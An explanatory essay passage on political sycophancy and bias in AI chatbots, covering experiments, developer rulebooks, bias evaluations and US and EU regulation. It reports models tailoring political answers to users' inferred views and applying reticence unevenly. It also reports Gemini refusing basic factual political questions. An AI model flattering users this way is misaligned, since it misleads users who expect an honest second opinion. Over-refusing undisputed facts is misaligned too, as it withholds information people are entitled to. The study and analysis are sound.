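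An AI can tailor its answers to a user's politics even if the user has never stated them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), users mostly rated models' guesses about their political views as somewhat or very accurate. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas to separate the effect of a stated opinion from that of an identity label, such as a description of a group of conservative voters. Some models shifted more in response to opinions and others to labels.

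A model that responds to a user's political label infers their views from a stereotype. Deleting political labels from an assistant's memory would prevent some of this, but the assistant could still adapt to the user's opinions. Telling the model to be a centrist would not be enough either. When Fu and colleagues gave five of the models a political persona, the models' starting positions changed, but they still shifted towards the user by about as much as without one.

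### When each listener hears agreement

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, can arise without anyone intending it. During training, people compare a model's answers and tend to prefer the agreeable ones, so the model learns to agree. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots validate users' opinions almost 50% more than other people do, and that users trust and prefer them.

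Sycophancy weakens the argument from consent. Someone who asks for an AI's opinion expects a second opinion, but a sycophantic model repeats the person's own view as if it had reached it independently.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, measured how a user's stated politics changed models' answers to 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. Without information about the user, six models gave answers closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the range fell to 14% to 43%. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85% to 93%, partly because it was already high.

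The models also seemed to treat users who revealed nothing about themselves as left-leaning. When asked which answer such a user wanted to hear, they chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. Part of the leftward lean in many tests may therefore come from models agreeing with a researcher they assume is left-leaning, though Törnberg and Schimmel do not dismiss the lean as an artefact.

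Timoneda's experiment used newer models and more natural conversations. The scripted users asked whether abortion should be legal and then pressed twice for a direct answer. In the table, a balanced answer that endorses no side counts as taking no position.

| System | Answers with no position | Positions in the rest (0 = always illegal, 10 = always legal) |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 7% | From 8.4 for strong liberals to 4.8 for strong conservatives |
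| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 92% | Moderate on average, and mostly given to strong conservatives |
| **Grok 4.3** | 85% | From about 4 for strong liberals to about 0 for strong conservatives |
| **DeepSeek V4 Flash** | 76% | Liberal for most users, but 0.1 for strong conservatives |
| **Mistral Small 3.2** | 78% | Liberal for everyone, from 6.7 to 8.4 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 100% | None |

The result for GPT-5.5 is the most reliable, because the other systems took positions so rarely that their averages are based on few answers. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3% of its answers to everyone else, and a user who got no opinion could not have known that other people got one. Claude did not consistently agree with the strong conservatives when it took a position.

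All six systems adapted their answers to the user's taste when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but they mostly did not do so on settled questions. Every system condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it. On climate change, four systems gave sceptics and non-sceptics almost the same answer, while Gemma often avoided answering sceptics. Grok's answers averaged 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user had revealed nothing, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. Developers can evidently train a model not to flatter its users about facts, and they could try to do the same for contested questions.

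A broadcaster with a mixed audience has the advantage that it cannot agree with everyone, whatever its editors intend. A politician who promised farmers one thing and food banks another once had to worry that the two groups would compare notes. Users of a private assistant seldom compare its answers, so contradictions between them are less likely to be noticed.

### Would the AI say it in public?

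One remedy is to let an AI say in private only what it would say in public. This rule would be too strict if it required the same words in both settings. Someone drafting a speech supporting a wealth tax may want blunt criticism that would embarrass them in front of others. And if the AI gave no opinions in public, it would also have to refuse every user who asked for one in private.

A more reasonable rule would let the AI say more in private, but not change its view to suit the listener. If it told the farmer that the tax was a bad idea, it would have to be willing to give the food bank manager the same answer to the same question, with the same evidence. Anthropic similarly suggests that Claude judge risky requests by imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message, because its replies are "more like policies than individual choices". For political questions, the imagined senders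 should include people who hope for opposite answers.

GPT-5.5's answers on abortion would fail this test, even if each would look reasonable in a newspaper. Developers could run the test as Timoneda did, by keeping the question fixed and changing what the user said beforehand. But a model that gave everyone the same one-sided case for the wealth tax would pass, so the rule could only supplement a norm of balance.

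## What AI developers and governments now require

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have published rules or instructions that affect how their models handle political questions, and the United States and the European Union have added their own requirements. Most of these rules depend on what a user asked for or whether a message targets particular people, and few depend on how many people will read or hear the message.

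A model often can't identify its audience. OpenAI's public rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), states that a model built into another company's product "has no way of knowing" whether there is a separate end user, or how its output relates to what that user sees. A request for 200 words on the wealth tax looks the same whether the text will go to one person's screen or to a newsreader. A special norm for broadcast would work only if somebody told the model where the text was going, or if the publisher took responsibility for applying the norm.

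### OpenAI's objective default

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Its root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers (here, the companies that build products on the models) and then those from users. Many of the Spec's rules are defaults. Only an explicit instruction can override some of these, while context can override the weakest, called guidelines. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly allows it to swear.

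The October 2025 version forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own. It counts selective emphasis and refusing to discuss controversial subjects as possible forms of steering. A model that refused to discuss the wealth tax at all could therefore break the rule, much as a radio station could once break its duty to cover public issues by ignoring them.

The model should also be objective by default. On a contested question, it should describe the significant views, give the strongest arguments for each, and divide its attention according to how widely accepted and well supported each view is. This guards against false balance, though acceptance and evidence can conflict. The Spec does not require neutrality on clear moral wrongs such as slavery and genocide.

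OpenAI rewrote the Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can still take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that the model should adopt a viewpoint only when users or developers explicitly tell it to, not by guessing at their preferences.

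An assistant can therefore write a speech against the wealth tax for a user who asks for one, but it should not start arguing against the tax because it remembers that the user owns a farm. The exception fits less well when a user asks for the model's own opinion, because that user has not named a side for it to take. The default of giving no personal opinion would then seem to apply, despite the request.

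Models do not always follow these rules. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, shifted its answers on abortion towards each user's politics. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

### Firmer rules for ChatGPT than for a radio station's tool

One of OpenAI's extra commitments for ChatGPT and its other consumer products is that customization and personalization will never override any rule above the level of a guideline. The default of objectivity appears to rank above that level because only an explicit request can change it, so a user's stored history should not weaken it. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to follow the same principles but does not require them to.

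If a radio station uses an OpenAI model to write its bulletins and tells it to favour lower taxes, that explicit developer instruction can replace the model's default of objectivity. If the station also offers listeners a chatbot, the station's instructions outrank the listeners', so a listener who asks for a balanced answer may not get one. The same model would therefore be held to a stricter norm of objectivity in a private ChatGPT conversation than in a broadcast to half a million people.

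British broadcasting law, by contrast, holds the station to due impartiality, whoever or whatever writes its scripts. This can coexist with OpenAI's approach because ChatGPT answers under OpenAI's name, while a station publishes under its own and, in Britain, is accountable to a regulator. In countries without such a regulator, audiences depend on the station's own standards.

OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects products with overly restrictive rules to lose customers in an open market. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot that refuses too much but weaker for one that is slanted, since a partisan station can attract listeners because of its slant.

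### General audiences and targeted groups

The October 2025 Spec allows the model to write persuasive political content for a general audience, such as a speech, but the model must not write content or give strategic advice that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group to manipulate their political views. In one of the Spec's examples, a user wants to persuade young Latina women in Texas to support stricter immigration policies. The model declines to target them but offers to help with a general message.

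A speech on national television might reach a thousand times as many people as the message to young women in Texas, yet the looser rule applies to it. The rule mainly governs text that a user will send to others, so it gives little guidance on what the model may tell the user directly.

Later versions appear to have kept this approach. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) says the 18 August 2026 update covered relationships with teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits, along with small changes and copy edits, and mentions no change to the political rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 rewrite with the previous version and found the company's "red lines" unchanged.

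One of those red lines forbids the use of OpenAI's models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. The word "scaled" makes audience size relevant only for manipulative messages. An honest editorial in favour of the wealth tax would not cross this line even if ten million people heard it.

The experiments on tailoring only modestly support this distinction, since general messages persuaded people nearly as well as tailored ones. A better reason to restrict targeting is that it lets a campaign promise different things to different groups without the groups finding out.

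The boundary is hard to draw in practice. A letter to every pensioner in the country addresses a demographic group and also reaches millions of people. It would be reasonable to allow a letter that explains how a wealth tax would affect pensions and to refuse one that plays on older people's fear of losing their homes.

Developers also have usage policies, which bind customers rather than models. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services for political campaigning or lobbying, so a campaign could break them by using a speech that the Spec allows the model to write. In 2025, Anthropic dropped a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content but continued to prohibit deception and the targeting of voters. Like OpenAI's Spec, its rule now gives more freedom to open argument than to targeted persuasion.

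### Anthropic's reason for reticence in private

Claude's Constitution discourages unsolicited political opinions and says Claude should give balanced information on contested questions. If a user asks directly for its view, Claude may decline to give it while acknowledging that it has one. Claude should still state settled facts plainly, even when some people dislike them. Companies that use Claude can change the default, for instance so that it gives one-sided arguments for debate practice.

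None of this depends on how many people see a particular answer. But Anthropic lists two differences between Claude and a human professional that also come up in concerns about broadcasting. Claude talks with an enormous number of people, and copies of the same model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound. The company therefore treats a private answer as part of a pattern that affects many people.

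This reasoning, which people more often use to justify strictness in broadcast, also supports a strict norm in chat. Such a norm disadvantages users who sincerely want a second opinion and could easily weigh it. Its benefit also depends on the model applying it consistently, and in the abortion experiment Claude took a position much more often with strong conservatives than with anyone else. A norm that Claude applied equally would protect users as a group better than a stricter norm that it applied unevenly.

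### Google and xAI

Google's published approach to its Gemini app is that the assistant should follow users' instructions without expressing a particular opinion or set of beliefs unless they tell it to. OpenAI's default similarly depends on what the user requests.

Google has also used refusal to handle election questions. In December 2023 it announced that it would limit which election questions its chatbot Bard (now Gemini) and its AI search summaries answered before the 2024 elections. Google applied the same precaution to both, although the chatbot answered one person at a time and many people could see much the same search summary. In March 2025 TechCrunch found that Gemini still sometimes declined basic factual questions about politics, so a restriction meant to avoid taking sides was also blocking undisputed facts.

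xAI has given Grok different instructions for different settings. It published them in May 2025, after the public replies about "white genocide". The instructions for public replies on X told Grok to be extremely sceptical and included the sentence "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." They also told it to stick to truth-seeking and neutrality. The instructions published for Grok's private chat at the time did not include this passage.

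The instruction to distrust mainstream sources was in Grok's public version, where more caution might be expected. Scepticism can help a model avoid repeating official errors, but an instruction that singles out mainstream sources can make it too ready to accept their critics' claims. The published instructions are only a partial guide to Grok's behaviour, because xAI changes them often and they do not show what the model learned in training.

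### How companies measure political bias

A rule about opinions is only as useful as the developer's means of checking it. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), researchers wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics. They asked about each topic in five ways, from a question in emotionally charged liberal language, through a neutral one, to a question in charged conservative language. Another model then graded the answers for five faults:

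- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- amplifying the user's political slant
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- refusing to engage without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than their predecessors. Charged prompts caused more bias than neutral ones, and strongly liberal prompts had the largest effect. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias.

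That last figure is a share of all responses, including those about recipes and computer code. If 5.75% of ChatGPT's traffic touched on politics or social issues, the share Anthropic found for American conversations with Claude, the rate among those responses could be as high as 0.17%, which is still low. But 0.01% of ten billion responses would be a million. Correlated influence also depends on whether those responses mostly leaned the same way, which the figure does not show.

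Anthropic's test measures even-handedness with pairs of opposed requests. It also measures whether the model acknowledges opposing perspectives and whether it refuses requests. Because the main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is an Anthropic model, OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts as a check, according to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*.

The graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one only acknowledged that the issue was complex and did not do what the user asked, or when both were helpful but one was clearer and more persuasive. Claude rated both kinds of pair as uneven. Claude's stricter judgement seems closer to how a user would experience even-handedness, since someone who asks for an essay and gets a polite evasion has not been treated equally. The disagreement also means that a model's score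 depends partly on which company's model grades it.

The Claude grader used the probabilities it assigned to possible ratings, while GPT-5 gave only written ratings, so the researchers could not set exactly the same confidence threshold for both.

Another approach is to test a model against its developer's whole rulebook. *SpecEval* (2025) does this for 16 models from six developers. In its main measure, each model judges its own responses against its developer's published rules, so it might overlook its own faults. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on the Anthropic rules then in force, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's. GPT-4.1 scored lower on some important rules, including the one on political manipulation. Both models are now old, but the result shows that a good average can hide a weakness on the rule that matters most for persuasion.

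None of these tests measures how well a model writes for a mass audience. Some requests produce essays that a user could publish, but the graders judge them as responses to the person who asked. They do not check which subjects a model chooses when nobody assigns one, or whether someone who came across the text without requesting it would find it fair.

Researchers could test a model's broadcasting by giving it one day's news reports and asking it for an hourly bulletin several hundred times. They could record which stories it led with, whose arguments it included and how often each side had the last word, then repeat the test with the parties' names swapped. People from both sides could rate the bulletins without seeing the editor's prompt. A model that did well in existing tests might still fail this one, because those tests check whether it answers opposed requests equally well, which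 does not require it to decide what is news.

### What the American government asks of the models it buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truthful about facts and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the end user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

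The order therefore makes allowances for requests and disclosure but does not distinguish between audiences. An agency might use one model to answer an official's private questions about tax and to draft a statement for the whole country. The same standard would apply to both uses, even though the public could not see the prompt behind the statement.

The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma that distorts AI. A neutrality rule that names only one side's supposed errors is a poor model of even-handedness, even if its general wording covers both sides. A vendor that wants to keep a government contract might correct a leftward lean more eagerly than a rightward one.

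In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documents from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model. Vendors must also give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. Vendors can therefore comply largely through documentation, and agencies do not have to show that a model is balanced when it writes for the public.

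### Ideological bias as consumer deception

A much broader proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would apply the existing ban on deceptive business practices to companies that market AI. The law firm Reed Smith summarizes deception as a material claim, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Under the proposal, a company could be deceiving users if it steered its model towards an undisclosed ideological objective.

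The argument is based on what users expect. The draft describes truth and accuracy as "in many cases implicit objectives in requests to AI systems", in a passage quoted by TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group. Someone who asks how a wealth tax works expects the most accurate explanation available. If the developer has secretly trained the model to make the tax look attractive, the user doesn't get what they asked for. This objection doesn't apply when a user requests a one-sided speech.

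A company could avoid the problem by making clear that it puts other objectives ahead of those that consumers requested or would expect, according to the extract in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). An openly partisan assistant could therefore be lawful. But the research on labels gives reason to doubt that many users would learn what they needed to know from a notice on a website.

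The proposal mainly concerns deliberate steering, so it is closest to neutrality of aim. An unintended lean from the training data would be harder to fit into its reasoning, although the legal test for deception is whether consumers are likely to be misled. The proposal also fits chat better than broadcast, because if a station bought a model that its developer had secretly slanted, the station would be the deceived customer, while its listeners would have bought nothing from the developer.

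The FTC also suggests that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to make companies alter their models' outputs to serve the state's ideological aims, and that federal law overrides such a statute where the two conflict. The ACLU (2026) objects in its comment that companies could then become liable for trying to comply with state anti-discrimination laws.

Groups that often disagree have opposed the proposal on free-speech grounds. EFF, Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future (2026) argue that it would make the FTC the judge of which outputs are accurate enough, and that its vagueness would let officials put improper pressure on developers. They also argue that requiring a disclaimer makes the constitutional problem worse. In *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation warns of a "Federal Truth Commission" and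 fears that a company that advertised a superior model could face enforcement because the government found the model's answers insufficiently supported.

TechFreedom adds that the Supreme Court has barred the government from seeking balance in public debate, "whatever the medium". This is too broad, since the Court upheld reply rules for radio in *Red Lion* and has never overruled that decision. The argument is stronger for chatbots, which don't need scarce radio frequencies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court also said that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance.

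TechFreedom's distinction between health claims and opinions is more useful for deciding what the FTC could reasonably do. The agency has acted against false claims about health but has not policed opinions on disputed questions of science, history or public debate. If a developer made its model misstate the current tax rate, the FTC could check the answer against the law. It has no similar way to establish whether the tax is fair, so the proposal is weakest on the contested questions where people most want neutrality.

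Some commenters treat this mainly as a consumer protection issue. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the national security think tank FDD, notes that Americans rely on AI for information and for financial, legal and medical decisions. That reliance is a good reason to forbid developers to lie about how their models work, but it does not require the government to decide which political answers are balanced.

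Both FTC commissioners voted to seek comments on the proposal, and the consultation closed on 31 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the proposal as still in consultation. Even a final policy statement would only explain how the agency interprets an existing law, and companies could challenge that interpretation in court.

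### European limits on targeting

European law comes closer to regulating the difference between a message for everyone and a message for selected people. The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers messages from political actors and messages designed to influence an election, a vote or legislation. It normally applies to paid messages and campaign activity. It excludes views people express in a personal capacity and generally also excludes unpaid opinions that the media publish under their own editorial responsibility.

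A political advertisement must carry a label and identify its sponsor. The sponsor may use personal data to target it online only if the data came from the person concerned and that person gave explicit, separate consent to its use for political advertising. The regulation forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions or ethnic origin. It also forbids using personal data to target online political advertisements at people who are more than a year below voting age.

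A party could therefore send the same labelled advertisement about the wealth tax to every adult in a country without asking for their consent. But it would need farmers' consent to use their personal data to target them online with a special version. As in OpenAI's Spec, narrowing the audience can bring a message under a stricter rule.

Most chatbot answers fall outside this regulation because no political sponsor is behind them. It would probably cover a chatbot that a party ran to win votes, but probably not an assistant that favoured the wealth tax because of its training, even if the assistant influenced more people. The law targets a campaign's use of money and data, so it does not cover an assistant that sways many users in the same direction when nobody has paid for it to campaign.

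Another European law, the AI Act, requires anyone who uses AI to write text to disclose that AI wrote it, but only if they publish the text to inform the public about matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a station whose editor did both could broadcast AI-written bulletins without the notice. The rule encourages human review but does not require the text to be balanced.

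The table compares these rules by what they make of audience size, the listener's request, tailoring and visibility.

| Rule | Audience size | Listener asked | Tailoring | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's objective default** | No difference | An explicit request for a side loosens it | A guess at the user's preferences does not loosen it | No difference |
| **OpenAI's limits on political manipulation** | Looser for general audiences, but a red line covers "scaled" manipulation | A request does not lift the ban | Exploiting a group's characteristics triggers the ban | No difference |
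| **Anthropic's Constitution** | Claude's total reach supports reticence in every setting | Claude may argue a side on request but keep its own view private | Limits on manipulation apply | Claude should be comfortable disclosing how it tries to influence someone |
| **Google's approach to Gemini** | Same election limits for chat and search summaries before the 2024 elections | A request can loosen the default | Follows the user's instructions | No stated difference |
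| **xAI's instructions of May 2025** | No stated difference | No stated difference | No stated difference | Extra scepticism in public replies |
| **US order on federal purchases** | No difference | Allows judgements that the user prompts | No specific limit | Allows judgements that the user can readily see |
| **FTC proposal** | No difference | The request shapes what a consumer expects | No specific limit | Clear disclosure may prevent deception |
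| **EU political advertising regulation** | No stricter for a larger audience | Consent concerns the use of data | Strict limits on using personal data online | Requires a label and the sponsor's name |
| **EU AI Act's rule on published text** | Covers text that informs the public | No difference | No difference | Publication triggers disclosure unless an editor takes responsibility |
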